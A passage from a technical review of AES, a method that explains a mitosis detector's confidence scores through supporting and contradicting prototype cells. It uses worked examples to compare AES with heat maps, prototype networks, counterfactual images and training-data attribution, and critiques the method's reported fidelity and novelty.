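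The penalty also helps with near-duplicates. Suppose the pool contains two almost identical mitotic figures. Least squares alone might give them weights of +2.0 and −1.6, which together act much like a single weight of +0.4. The fit would be fine, but the display would present one figure as strong support and the other as strong contradiction. Penalised regression avoids this pair of weights because its penalty is nine times that of a single +0.4.

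A third approach picks prototypes that represent the pool as a whole. *Hybrid Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes a network that chooses its RBF centres with K-medoids, which groups the examples and takes the most central member of each group. Each centre is a real example rather than an average, so a doctor can look at it. But the centres stay the same for every patient, so an unusual cell may have none nearby.

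AES, by contrast, seems to choose its images separately for each case. That is the most natural meaning of "adaptive", and it fits the journal abstract's phrase "case-specific explanations", although neither abstract defines the word. Pattern Computer's press release uses "adaptable" more loosely, to describe applying the method to other diagnostic tasks. "Adaptive" could also mean that the number of images varies, with more used where the confidence surface is more complicated. That would be sensible, but nothing in the abstracts supports this reading.

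Whichever rule AES uses, a large pool will usually contain many small sets of images that approximate the score about equally well. Swapping one typical mitotic figure for another would hardly change the error. The selected images are therefore one of many adequate accounts of the score, and they don't show that the network "used" these particular cells, since it computed the score before AES selected any images.

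### Reading a clear case and a borderline one

*Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* describes a skin-lesion system that gives some idea of what such a display can look like. Its screen shows the original image with the network's classification, a map of the areas that counted for and against that classification, prototypes from the same class (four in the example given, a mole), and one counter-example from another class. The prototypes and the counter-example are synthetic images generated by a second network. AES shows real cells, which has the advantage that a pathologist can ask where a cell came from and who labelled it.

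The skin-lesion display can also reassure users too much. Its prototypes are "designed to bolster the user's confidence", and a screen with four images in favour and one against looks convincing even when the network's confidence was low. AES could avoid this by showing how much each image contributes, so that the display reflects how strongly the score favours one class.

For cell A in the invented example, a pathologist would see a mitotic figure that closely resembles the new cell and contributes +0.353, and a dying cell that resembles it much less and contributes −0.114. The pathologist should be able to check at a glance that the resemblance lies in the chromosomes and not just in the stain.

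If a cell C is at distances of 1.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2 from the same four prototypes, the contributions are +0.243, +0.097, −0.212 and −0.097, and the estimate is 0.530. C only just counts as mitotic because it looks about as much like a dying cell as a dividing one. The pathologist can look for the features that usually separate the two, such as the smooth, round outline of a dying nucleus, and may well classify C more confidently than the network did.

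A cell D that lies 3 units from all four prototypes gets an estimate of 0.502, almost the same as C's, but for a different reason. D resembles none of the prototypes, so its estimate is just the baseline. D might be a fold in the tissue or a kind of cell that the pool lacks, and comparing it with the prototypes would waste time. If a display showed only the score and the images, without distances or contributions, C and D would look much alike.

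Other prototype methods have the same problem. *A Novel Hybrid CNN-ViT-Based Bi-Directional Cross-Guidance Fusion-Driven Breast Cancer Detection Model* describes a classifier for mammograms that gives lower confidence to images at similar distances from its benign and malignant prototypes. Its designers consider this a natural measure of uncertainty. But a radiologist would want to know whether an image is close to both prototypes or far from both, and the lower confidence doesn't distinguish these cases.

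Belief function theory can distinguish a cell with conflicting evidence from a cell with no evidence. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) describes Denœux's result that an RBF network with a logistic output in effect treats each prototype as a piece of evidence for one of two classes. The network combines these pieces by Dempster's rule, a formula for combining independent evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. In the standard version, evidence of strength w leaves a share exp(−w) uncommitted. If a cell has evidence of strength 2 on each side, the combined result puts 46% of belief on mitotic, 46% on not mitotic and 7% on neither. If it has no evidence, 100% stays uncommitted. The logistic score is 0.5 in both cases, so the software must calculate the uncommitted share separately to show the difference. AES could display that share with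 almost no extra computation, and doing so would serve the journal abstract's aim of helping clinicians "assess uncertainty" better than the score alone.

For a cell like D, the network's score may also differ greatly from the surrogate's. *The Compact Support Neural Network* traces this to the design of ordinary artificial neurons, which respond strongly to inputs anywhere on one side of a dividing plane, however far away. A network built from them can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. The paper proposes a modified RBF neuron that does not respond beyond a set distance from its centre. The AES detector is a conventional network, so it might well score D at 0.98 while a surrogate built on distant prototypes stays near 0.5. The software could warn the pathologist that it has no good explanation, which would be more informative than showing four irrelevant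 images.

### What the user's controls change

In the preprint, AES lets clinicians adjust the threshold and choose prototypes. In the press release, Pattern Computer says more broadly that clinicians can adjust "decision-making parameters".

Moving the threshold changes decisions but not scores. If a pathologist raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, cell C no longer counts as a mitotic figure, but its score and the four contributions stay the same. Each image's label switches between supporting and contradicting the decision, so the dying cell, which contradicted the old decision, supports the new one.

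Some software has more than one threshold. Qi and colleagues set theirs at 0.1 for the network that proposes candidates and 0.5 for the one that checks them. Lowering the first would bring in more cells to check, and perhaps to explain, while lowering the second would add some of the rejected candidates to the count. A pathologist who moves a slider should know which threshold it controls.

A new threshold also applies to every cell on the slide, not just the one on the screen. Lowering it to include one convincing mitotic figure may also let in dozens of lookalikes elsewhere, which could change the tumour's grade. If each pathologist sets a personal threshold, counts of the same slide will differ again. It would be safer for a laboratory to choose one threshold, test it on its own slides and keep it fixed, and for pathologists to overrule the detector on individual cells.

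Choosing different prototypes should change only the explanation, but whether it does depends on the software. If a pathologist removes the dying cell from the explanation of cell B and the software keeps the other weights as they are, the estimate rises from 0.297 to 0.606, above the threshold, though the network still scores B at about 0.3. Software that displayed this estimate, or worse, used it to decide, would let the choice of examples change the result. Refitting the weights would bring the estimate back towards 0.3 as far as the remaining images allow. In either case, the screen should show the network's own score next to the estimate so that any gap is visible.

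Replacing prototypes can still change the pathologist's diagnosis. A pathologist who already suspects that B is dividing could replace the dying cell with another mitotic figure and then find the new display persuasive, though it contains no new information about B. It therefore seems better to let pathologists add prototypes than remove them, or at least to keep the software's original choice on the screen.

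A milder option would be to restrict the pool instead of picking single images. A pathologist grading a breast cancer could ask for prototypes only from human breast tissue, or only from slides stained in the same laboratory, and the software would then select and fit as usual. The fit might be a little worse because the pool is smaller, but the pathologist would be comparing the case with similar material, and nobody would have picked the images by hand. The preprint mentions selecting examples to suit "specific diagnostic needs", which could include restricting the pool. This is probably the most defensible use of the control.

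## What a close fit to the network shows

An AES display assigns each image a contribution to the confidence score. These contributions come from the surrogate, not the detector, so they explain the detector's score only if the surrogate closely matches it. If the surrogate estimates 0.55 for a cell that the detector scored at 0.90, the contributions add up to 0.55, and the pathologist sees an explanation of that number instead of the detector's score.

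Banik and colleagues write in their abstract that the prototypes approximate the confidence surface "with high fidelity" and add a formula in brackets. The University of Pittsburgh's copy of the abstract has a placeholder in place of the formula, so both the measure and its value are missing. The measure is probably R-squared (R²), the usual one for a fit to a continuous quantity. The same copy shows the F1 score of 0.84 as ordinary text, so the missing formula presumably needed mathematical typesetting, as the superscript in R² would. The press release gives no fidelity figure either.

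### What R-squared measures

R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the network's scores:

R² = 1 − Σ (network's score − estimated confidence)² / Σ (network's score − mean score)²

R² is 1 if every estimate is exact, 0 if the surrogate does only as well as giving the mean score for every input, and negative if it does worse. The scores and estimates in this table are invented.

| Inputs | Network's scores | Estimates | R² |
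|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.90, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.34, 0.55, 0.83 | 0.97 |
| All confident | 0.96, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.92, 0.96 | −9.8 |
| All eight together | as above | as above | 0.97 |

In the first row, the squared errors add up to 0.0054 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.21, so R² is 1 − 0.0054/0.21 = 0.97. The errors in the second row are the same size, but the scores hardly vary. The scores' squared deviations add up to only 0.0005, so R² is 1 − 0.0054/0.0005 = −9.8.

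The typical error (the root mean square) is 0.037 in both rows, and a pathologist would not treat a cell differently because the estimate was 0.94 instead of 0.98. R² depends on both the size of the errors and how much confidence varies in the region tested. It tends to be high where the region crosses the decision boundary and low in the middle of a cluster of clear mitotic figures, even if the surrogate is equally accurate in both.

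If researchers pool inputs from different cells, as in the third row, R² is 0.97, even though the mean of the two separate values is −4.4. A high pooled R² may mostly show that the surrogates can tell clear mitotic figures from borderline cells, which is much easier than tracking how the score changes around one cell. It would be more informative to report the typical error alongside R², with separate values for cells near the threshold, where explanations are most useful.

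Banik and colleagues also claim that the explanations "faithfully capture local decision boundaries", but R² doesn't measure this directly. With a threshold of 0.58, the third input in the first row counts as mitotic by the network's score of 0.60 but not by the surrogate's estimate of 0.55. The surrogate would then disagree with the network on one decision in four, despite an R² of 0.97. To support their claim, the researchers would need to count how often the surrogate and the network make the same decision.

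### Which inputs the test used

A surrogate with four prototypes has four weights to adjust, and least squares can almost always adjust them to match four scores exactly. R² on those four inputs would then be 1 whatever the detector was doing. A fair test needs inputs not used in the fitting. Banik and colleagues do not say in the abstract whether they tested on such inputs, or how many cells they tested.

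The risk grows with the number of prototypes. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) says developers must tune this number, since too many prototypes lead to overfitting and too few to underfitting. In its credit loan example, experts thought two prototypes were too few to represent the data and preferred three or four. Pathologists might well prefer a similar number, but that wouldn't show that four images are enough to follow the detector's confidence.

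The kind of input matters too. Few labelled cells may lie close to a given candidate, so developers often fill the neighbourhood with artificial points. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a rule-based method for explaining single predictions, warns that parts of a surrogate can then rest on no real examples. LUX starts from real data near the case and generates more only to balance the classes or clarify an uncertain boundary. In AES, an artificial point might be a feature vector that no image of a cell could produce. If half the test inputs were like this, a high R² would partly describe the detector's behaviour on inputs it will never receive. LUX also extends the neighbourhood with points around the decision boundary, which is sensible for an explanation that contrasts two classes. In AES, this would also tend to raise R², because the scores would vary more.

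The abstracts contain no ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method and measure the effect. An ablation of AES would show how much the choice of prototypes matters. Researchers could plot fidelity against the number of prototypes, and replace the selected cells with random ones of the same classes. If random cells gave nearly the same fit, the selection would be adding little. *COMIX* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a classifier that explains its decisions through training images, and found a trade-off between performance and concise explanation when the number of neighbours and features varied.

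They also contain no sentence on limits. The closest thing is the word "locally" in the journal abstract, since a local approximation need not hold far from the case. Pattern Computer's press release gives no technical limits either, only the standard legal warning about forward-looking statements.

### Matching the score, showing the computation and being right

A surrogate is "faithful" if it matches the network's output, and a high R² on inputs left out of the fitting is good evidence that it does. A high R² is very little evidence that the prototypes reflect how the network computes that output, and no evidence that the network is right about whether the cell is dividing.

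Different computations can produce the same decisions. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) gives a mathematical example that is unusually close to AES. It starts with a support vector machine, which classifies a new input by weighing its similarity to selected training examples from two classes. With the paper's Gaussian similarity function, the machine computes the same kind of weighted sum as the standard RBF surrogate. The researchers then construct a three-layer neural network that computes its result differently but always makes the same decision, so no one could tell from the decisions alone which of the two had made them.

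The same work shows that the weighted sum can be misleading even about what would change a decision. The sum has bumps around the training examples, and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, often has little to do with the direction of the decision boundary. For example, suppose a surrogate has a baseline of 0.5 and a width of 1. It uses two examples, a mitotic figure with a weight of +0.40 and a dying cell 2 units away with a weight of −0.35. A new cell that lies 0.5 units from the mitotic figure, on the side facing away from the dying cell, gets an estimate of 0.838. If the new cell moves 0.1 units towards the dying cell, the estimate rises to 0.850, because the cell has also moved closer to the mitotic figure. If a pathologist asked how the cell would have to differ to count as non-dividing, the surrogate's gradient would give the strange answer that it should be less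 like the dying cell.

Suppose a detector has learned to score cells by darkness alone. If most dividing cells in the pool are dark and most others are pale, a surrogate could fit its scores very well. The pathologist would see dark mitotic figures as supporting examples and pale nuclei as contradicting ones, and would naturally assume that the shape of the chromosomes had mattered. AES could expose the mistake if the pool also contained dark lookalikes. The detector would score those highly too, so the surrogate would probably give some of them positive weights, and a cell labelled as dying would appear among the supporting images. This is an advantage of showing expert labels, but it depends on which cells the software selects.

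A more direct test is to change the image and measure how the detector's score changes. Researchers could lighten the stain without changing the shape, or smooth the chromosomes into a round lump that is just as dark. *SACX*, a paper on explaining why an image classifier did not choose some other class, uses this kind of test when it removes the regions that seem to count against the other class and measures how far that class's score rises. If AES's prototypes suggest that chromosome shape matters, changing the shape should change the detector's score.

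Prototypes also don't identify the training images responsible for a score. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes methods designed to do this, such as influence functions, which estimate how the result would change if a given image counted for slightly more or less in training. A labelled cell could be very close to the case in AES without having been in the training set. Even if it was, it could have almost no influence on the score, because the network learned the same thing from thousands of similar cells.

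*Computer-Aided Assessment of Melanocytic Lesions by Means of a Mitosis Algorithm* reports detection errors by a network developed for breast cancer and tested on ten pigmented skin lesions. The network found real mitotic figures, but it also marked melanin pigment, nuclei of oil glands and spindle-shaped nuclei. *Current Trends and Future Directions of Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence* gives numbers for a study of 99 cases that is very probably the same project. The network marked 2,868 objects, and the 825 that remained as candidates after selection still included many false positives.

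Suppose such a detector gave a clump of pigment a score of 0.93. AES could retrieve the dark mitotic figures closest to it in feature space, and the surrogate could reproduce the score almost exactly. The explanation would be faithful to the network even though the detection was wrong. It could still be useful, because a pathologist who saw brown granules next to bars of chromosomes would probably reject the detection at once. But a pool drawn only from breast cancer probably wouldn't contain any pigment to serve as a contradicting prototype. MIDOG++ would be a better source because it includes human melanoma.

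Two networks can also disagree about the same cell. In Qi and colleagues' software, one network proposes candidates and another checks them. If the first scored a candidate at 0.9 and the second scored it at 0.1, AES could in principle explain both scores with high fidelity, even though at least one judgement would be wrong.

### Whether similar feature vectors look similar

The abstracts report no test of whether cells that are close in feature space also look alike to pathologists, and studies of other prototype methods give mixed results.

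In *CaliDent-Net*, a paper on classifying dental X-rays, a clinician looked at 40 randomly chosen retrievals and judged 38 to be consistent with the category the network had predicted. The other two involved low-contrast images of cavities and fillings. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The researchers note that the clinician was a co-author and was not blinded. The clinician's question was also easier than the one AES raises, because a prototype can belong to the predicted category and still look nothing like the case. For example, a mitosis can appear as a bar of chromosomes seen from the side or as two separating sets.

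In *CountXplain*, a paper on counting cells, biologists confirmed in a survey that the patterns the network had learned for cells and for background artefacts were relevant. This too is evidence about the patterns in general, not about whether a particular pattern resembles a particular cell.

The most discouraging result comes from *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, which tested ProtoPNet, a network that learns its prototypes during training, on benign and malignant breast tissue. With one prototype per class, it reached about 85% accuracy, but the malignant prototype was medically irrelevant. With two per class, three of the four were irrelevant. With ten per class, accuracy stayed about the same, but each class had only two distinct prototypes and the malignant ones were still irrelevant. So good accuracy did not ensure medically relevant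 prototypes. AES avoids part of this problem because its prototypes are cells that experts have labelled, but the detector may still match them to the case using irrelevant features, such as the tissue around the cell.

A better test would be to show pathologists a candidate and two labelled cells, one much closer to it in feature space than the other, and ask which looks more like the candidate. Guessing would give 50% agreement with the detector. Both labelled cells should be of the same class, because otherwise the pathologists could do well just by recognising which cell was dividing.

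### Whether the same images come back

Rescanning a slide or shifting the detector's box by a few pixels should barely affect the score of a clear mitotic figure, but it can change which prototypes AES selects, because an image is either in the set or out of it. Suppose the software picks the nearest mitotic figure, and two candidates lie at distances of 0.80 and 0.82. A shift of just over 0.01 in the case's feature vector could reverse their order, and the software would then show a different image. With a weight of 0.40 and a width of 1, the two images would have contributed 0.290 and 0.286 before the shift, so the switch would barely change the estimate.

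Replacing one example with another does little harm if both are typical mitotic figures. It is more worrying if a slight blur replaces a dying cell with another mitotic figure, because the pathologist would then see a different argument about the same cell. Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner write that explanation methods based on surrogates still have critical weaknesses in fidelity, robustness and sensitivity. They had a reason to stress these weaknesses, since they were proposing a method without a surrogate, but the concern applies to AES. *Adaptive Example Selection* calls the visual insights "robust" in its abstract without reporting a stability test there, and the journal abstract doesn't report one either.

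Such a test would take little extra work, because detection software that cuts a slide into overlapping tiles already processes some cells twice, with slightly different surroundings each time. Researchers could run AES on both versions of each cell and divide the number of prototypes the two sets share by the number of distinct prototypes across both sets. Two sets of four with three prototypes in common would score 3/5 = 0.6. Researchers should also record how much the detector's score changed. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.4 between the two tiles, the prototypes ought to change too, and an explanation that stayed the same would fail to show the detector's instability.

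## How the method differs from other ways of explaining image classifiers

AES explains a cell's score by showing other cells. Most other methods mark parts of the image, generate an altered image, or require a network designed from the start to be easier to follow.

| Method | What it needs | What the pathologist sees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | An existing network and a pool of labelled cells | A few real cells that support or contradict the judgement | The fitted function may not match the network, and the cells may not look alike |
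| Heat map | An existing network | The image, coloured where the network responded | It shows where the network responded but not to what |
| Prototype network | A new network that compares images with learned patterns | The patterns that match best | Patterns can be duplicates or medically irrelevant |
| Counterfactual image | A classifier linked to an image generator | A version of the image that gets a different result | The generator can add errors of its own |
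| Network trained on pathologists' terms | Images annotated with those terms | Named features, outlined on the image | The network may apply the right term for a bad reason |

### Heat maps and image regions

Grad-CAM, the best-known heat-map method, uses the network's last feature maps. For each map it calculates how much the class score would rise if the values in the map rose slightly, and averages this over all positions to get a weight. The heat at a position is then

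heat = max(0, Σ aₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the value of map k at that position and aₖ is the map's weight. Suppose two maps have weights of +0.5 and −0.8. A position with values of 3 and 1 gets a heat of 0.7. A position with values of 1 and 3 would get −1.9, which the formula turns into 0. The standard display therefore leaves out evidence against the class, which AES shows as contradicting prototypes.

Grad-CAM is also coarse. On the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, a dividing cell covers only about two positions in each direction, too few to distinguish a bar of chromosomes from a round lump. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with four related methods on prostate tissue. One of these, Grad-CAM++, also highlights broad areas, while the other three work at the level of pixels.

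Pixel-level methods give finer detail but have their own problems. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the image with a baseline image that is usually black. It multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the path between the two images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a chromosome pixel might be 0.15 and a pixel of pale cytoplasm 0.85. If their average gradients were equal, the chromosome pixel would get less than a fifth of the credit that the cytoplasm pixel gets, just because it is dark. A white baseline, which resembles empty glass on a slide, seems a better choice for mitotic figures.

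LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the network's scores. It divides the image into regions, hides them in different combinations, and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. For a candidate cell, the result might be

estimated confidence = 0.10 + 0.60 × clump + 0.05 × rest of cell + 0.15 × surroundings

where each region counts as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. With everything visible, the estimate is 0.90. In 2019, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* applied LIME to a network that looks for cancer in lymph nodes. That work is now mainly of historical interest, but LIME is still a close relative of AES, because both fit a simple function to a network's scores around one case.

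In this example, LIME shows that the surrounding tissue adds 0.15 to the score, which a pathologist could hardly work out from a set of prototypes. But the clump's weight of 0.60 would look the same whether the cell was dividing or dying. LIME also has to run the network on cells with missing parts, which are unlike anything in the network's training data.

Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) object in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* that heat maps often provide "pseudo-explainability" and carry a high risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The objection is especially strong for mitosis detection because the detector has already drawn a box around the cell, so a bright spot on the chromosomes adds little. A pathologist who thinks the cell is dividing could easily take the spot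 as confirmation.

### Networks that classify by prototypes

ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, compares parts of an image with learned patterns as a step in classifying it. In a typical version, the network turns an image 224 pixels wide into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of 128 numbers. Each prototype is also a list of 128 numbers. The network measures the distance d from each prototype to every position and converts it into a similarity:

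similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001))

The similarity is 9.2 at a distance of zero, 4.6 at 0.1 and 0.7 at 1. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the image, and a weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each class. During training, the software periodically replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so that users can look at it.

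ProtoPNet computes its score from similarities to prototypes, so it needs no surrogate model and the prototypes' contributions add up exactly to the score. But it uses the same prototypes for every case, and these are usually parts of images, whereas AES seems to pick whole cells for each new candidate.

The prototypes can also be poor. In *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, ProtoPNet reached about 85% accuracy with duplicated and irrelevant prototypes, but that figure came from one of five splits of the data. It averaged 80.9% across all five, compared with 84.9% for an ordinary network. Three pathologists rated the medical relevance of its prototypes, giving them an average of 59% of the maximum score. When the researchers trained the same design three times, the malignant prototypes scored 4%, 63% and 71%, so the quality of the explanation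 depended heavily on the training run.

The researchers blame the irrelevant prototypes on the small number of classes. When they trained ProtoPNet to tell two bird species apart, it relied on irrelevant parts of the photographs, such as the background. With 50 species, that shortcut no longer worked, and the prototypes became fairly relevant. So they divided the benign and malignant images into clusters and trained the network to recognise each cluster as a separate class. With two clusters per class, accuracy rose to 88.3% and relevance to 73%. Accuracy varied by several points between splits, so its improvement is less certain than it looks.

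Mitosis detection also has only two classes, so a ProtoPNet trained for it would probably have the same problem. Developers could try splitting mitotic figures by phase and imposters by type.

Bhattacharyya, Dutta and Mitra (2026) extend the approach to whole slides in *Adaptive Prototype-Based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer*. Their network, ADAPT, identifies Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which describe how far the glands in a prostate tumour have lost their normal structure. It learns prototypes from small labelled patches, adjusts them using labels for whole slides, and then learns to give each prototype a relevance weight between 0 and 1 for each patch. With four prototypes per class, ADAPT had an average F1 score of 0.83 on held-out slides and 0.82 on 119 slides from a separate dataset.

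Some of ADAPT's prototypes matched connective tissue, benign glands, noise or the wrong Gleason pattern. These had weights below 0.5, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues regard as evidence that the weighting works. That is reasonable, but an irrelevant prototype with a low, nonzero weight can still affect the result. The weighting step raised F1 only from 0.813 to 0.831. Most of the improvement came earlier, from training on whole slides.

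*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoMIL, a method that lets people remove irrelevant evidence altogether. It is unrelated to the earlier method of the same name in *ProtoMIL* (2021), which learns prototypical parts. The 2025 method starts with an existing pathology network that represents each patch of tissue as 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses its input using only a few active units at a time, converts these numbers into 2,048 possible "concepts", of which only 74 were ever active across 7.7 million patches. The software illustrates each concept with the ten patches that activate it most, chosen from a set of 20,000, and a pathologist can then name it.

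A classifier then scores the whole slide. The contribution of a concept is

contribution = class weight × Σ (attention × activation)

where the sum runs over all patches, and attention is the share of the total that the network gives to each patch. In the classifier for prostate slides, three of the ten concepts that contributed most had no diagnostic value. They represented blur and the edges of the tissue. The researchers set the irrelevant concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on prostate slides stayed at 91.6%, and on lymph node slides it went from 90.7% to 92.6%. With a test set of about 130 lymph node slides, that gain is only two or three slides.

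The intervention did not make the classifier noticeably worse, but it may not have removed all the information about blur. The pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts from lymph node slides and 86% of those from prostate slides represented a single feature. The rest were mixtures of features, and some could still carry information about focus.

If AES's prototypes suggest that a detector relies on blur, developers can retrain the detector, but AES gives them no labelled unit to switch off.

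### Images altered to change the result

A counterfactual image shows how a case would have to look for a classifier to judge it differently. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, generate such images with software called MoPaDi. An encoder condenses a tile of tissue into 512 numbers, from which a classifier computes its scores. MoPaDi shifts the numbers towards another class:

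new features = old features + α × 512 × d

Here d is the direction that raises the other class's score, and α sets the step size. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, turns the new numbers back into an image. Increasing α gives a series of images that starts with the original and ends with one the classifier assigns to the other class.

The researchers tested MoPaDi on several tasks, including distinguishing bowel tumours from normal lining and one type of lung cancer from another. At one step size, 98.8% of the altered lung tiles changed class. Four raters who looked at 150 real and 150 synthetic tiles mistook 41.7% of the synthetic ones for real. When MoPaDi altered images of bowel tumours to look normal, the raters saw abnormal nuclei disappear and mucus-producing cells appear, as expected. But some squamous lung tumours kept squamous features even after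 the classifier classified them as adenocarcinoma, which suggests that it gave more weight to other features.

MoPaDi can also help separate the effect of the stain from that of tissue structure, which AES cannot do. The researchers combined the original structure with the altered stain, and the altered structure with the original stain. They then measured how much each change affected the score when made first and when made second, and averaged the two. Suppose the classifier's raw score is 0 for the original image, 1 with only the stain changed, 6 with only the structure changed and 9 with both changed. The stain adds 1 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, so its share is 2. The structure adds 6 if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its share is 7.

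They applied this to a classifier for microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that affects the treatment of bowel cancer. When they altered images towards the unstable class, the raw score rose by a median of 8.9. Structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and stain for a median of 1.1. The separation is approximate because software can't transfer a stain perfectly without changing the structure, but the same approach could test whether a mitosis detector relies on chromosome shape or on darkness.

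The instability classifier was mediocre, with an area under the curve of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat its images as a check on what the classifier had learned rather than as evidence about biology. They also had to train a separate image generator for each dataset, using four or eight high-end graphics processors for the bowel datasets. Their classifiers take their input from MoPaDi's own encoder, so explaining an existing Faster R-CNN would require linking the generator to the detector's features.

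AES avoids this by showing existing cells, but two real cells differ in many ways. If a supporting and a contradicting prototype differ in phase, stain and surroundings, the pathologist has to guess which difference affected the detector's output. A counterfactual image changes much less of the original.

### Explanations in pathologists' words

Mittmann and colleagues trained their network, GleasonXAI, to outline features that pathologists already have names for, such as single cells or glomeruloid glands. Each term belongs to one Gleason pattern, so the network's explanation also gives the grade. The training data were 1,015 images of small tissue cores. Of the 54 pathologists who took part, 47 annotated the images with these terms, with three pathologists annotating each image.

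The pathologists often disagreed, so the researchers used soft labels. If two of the three chose one term for a pixel and the third chose another, the network learned from shares of 0.67 and 0.33 rather than from the majority term alone. The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is the F1 score applied to pixels. GleasonXAI scored 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a network trained directly on Gleason patterns, so in this case the explanation did not reduce accuracy.

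The main drawback of GleasonXAI's approach is the annotation it requires. Experts had to outline and name features, while AES needs to know only whether each cell is mitotic. Some terms were still rare, with the main ones appearing in between 57 and 729 images each and some of the finer ones in none. For mitosis, developers could take part of the vocabulary from Ivan and colleagues' phase labels, but they would also need terms for imposters, such as "smooth round nucleus".

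Words also don't show how the network recognised the feature. It might correctly label a group of cells while relying on the colour of the tissue around them. A pathologist who sees the correct term has little reason to suspect this, but might notice it if a set of AES prototypes all had the same odd colour.

### Whether explaining graded confidence is new

AES explains graded confidence, but earlier methods also go beyond discrete classes. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score, LIME can fit a probability, and *CountXplain* uses prototypes to explain a cell count. Banik and colleagues are therefore wrong to contrast AES with "prior methods focused on discrete class predictions".

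Prototype networks also combine evidence from opposing classes into a graded score. In ADAPT, training starts with a weight of +1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between the prototype and every other class. Suppose a similar network had one mitotic and one non-mitotic prototype and kept these weights. A cell with a similarity of 3 to the mitotic prototype and 1 to the non-mitotic prototype would get raw scores of 2.5 for mitotic and −0.5 for non-mitotic, which gives a confidence of 0.95 that it is mitotic. If its similarity to the non-mitotic prototype rose to 2.5, the confidence would fall to 0.68.

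A narrower claim is more plausible. ProtoPNet and ADAPT are new networks, while AES explains the score of an existing one through real examples for and against. But methods that attribute a prediction to training images had already done something similar. Yeh and colleagues introduced representer points in 2018. If developers train the last layer of a network with a standard penalty on large weights, its raw score can be written exactly as

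raw score = Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · f)

where f is the feature vector of the case, fᵢ is that of training image i, and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For a two-class network, aᵢ is proportional to the label (1 or 0) minus the network's confidence in that training image. A mitotic figure scored at 0.95 gets a weight proportional to 0.05, and one scored at 0.60 gets 0.40. A non-mitotic cell scored at 0.30 gets −0.30. When the products are positive, as they usually are, mitotic examples raise the score and non-mitotic ones lower it, much like the supporting and contradicting prototypes in AES.

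Unlike AES, representer points spread the score over the whole training set, so the top four images may account for very little of it. Their similarity measure also grows with the size of the numbers in a feature vector, so the same few images can dominate the explanations of many cases. AES fits a small set of images near one case, which should make its explanations easier to read, but the images' contributions don't add up exactly to the score.

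To estimate how a score would change without a given training image, Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017:

change in score ≈ (1/n) ∇p · H⁻¹∇L

Here n is the number of training images, ∇p describes how the case's score changes with the network's parameters, and ∇L describes how the error on the missing image changes with them. H is a matrix that describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. This approach also explains a graded score. For a network with millions of parameters, H is too large to calculate in full, and the usual approximations can be unreliable.

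Showing the nearest labelled examples is simpler still. If seven of the ten nearest cells are mitotic, the software can report 0.7, although this number reflects the experts' labels, not the network's confidence. Averaging the network's scores for those ten cells would give a crude surrogate. AES should easily outperform it, and the comparison would show how much AES's fitted weights add. The abstracts of Banik and colleagues' paper and *Adaptive Example Selection* report no comparison with this or any other method of explanation.

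For each case, AES chooses a few real images from both classes and fits their weights to an existing detector's confidence. This combination may well be new, at least for mitosis detection. It would be a useful refinement of earlier methods, but a smaller advance than the abstract suggests.

### Explaining afterwards or building in

*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* distinguishes post hoc methods, which explain the predictions of a network too complex to understand directly, from ante hoc systems, which are interpretable by design. AES is post hoc, like Grad-CAM and LIME. ProtoPNet, ADAPT, ProtoMIL and GleasonXAI were designed to be interpretable.

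People who favour building interpretability into a network argue that an explanation produced afterwards can be wrong about the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. The researchers who tested ProtoPNet on breast tissue add that a heat map marks a region without showing what the network computes from it, so it may even support false reasoning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also complain that post hoc results can change with noise or with the choice of layer. For a high-stakes diagnosis, they want the comparison with known examples to be part of the decision.

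Žigutytė and colleagues have a different aim, which is to audit existing classifiers, including poor ones. They argue that counterfactual images can suggest biological hypotheses when the classifier is strong, and can expose shortcuts or a dependence on the stain when it is weak. Explaining an existing network also has a practical advantage. A laboratory that has validated a detector on its own slides would have to repeat that work if it switched to a new network, but it could add AES without changing any scores.

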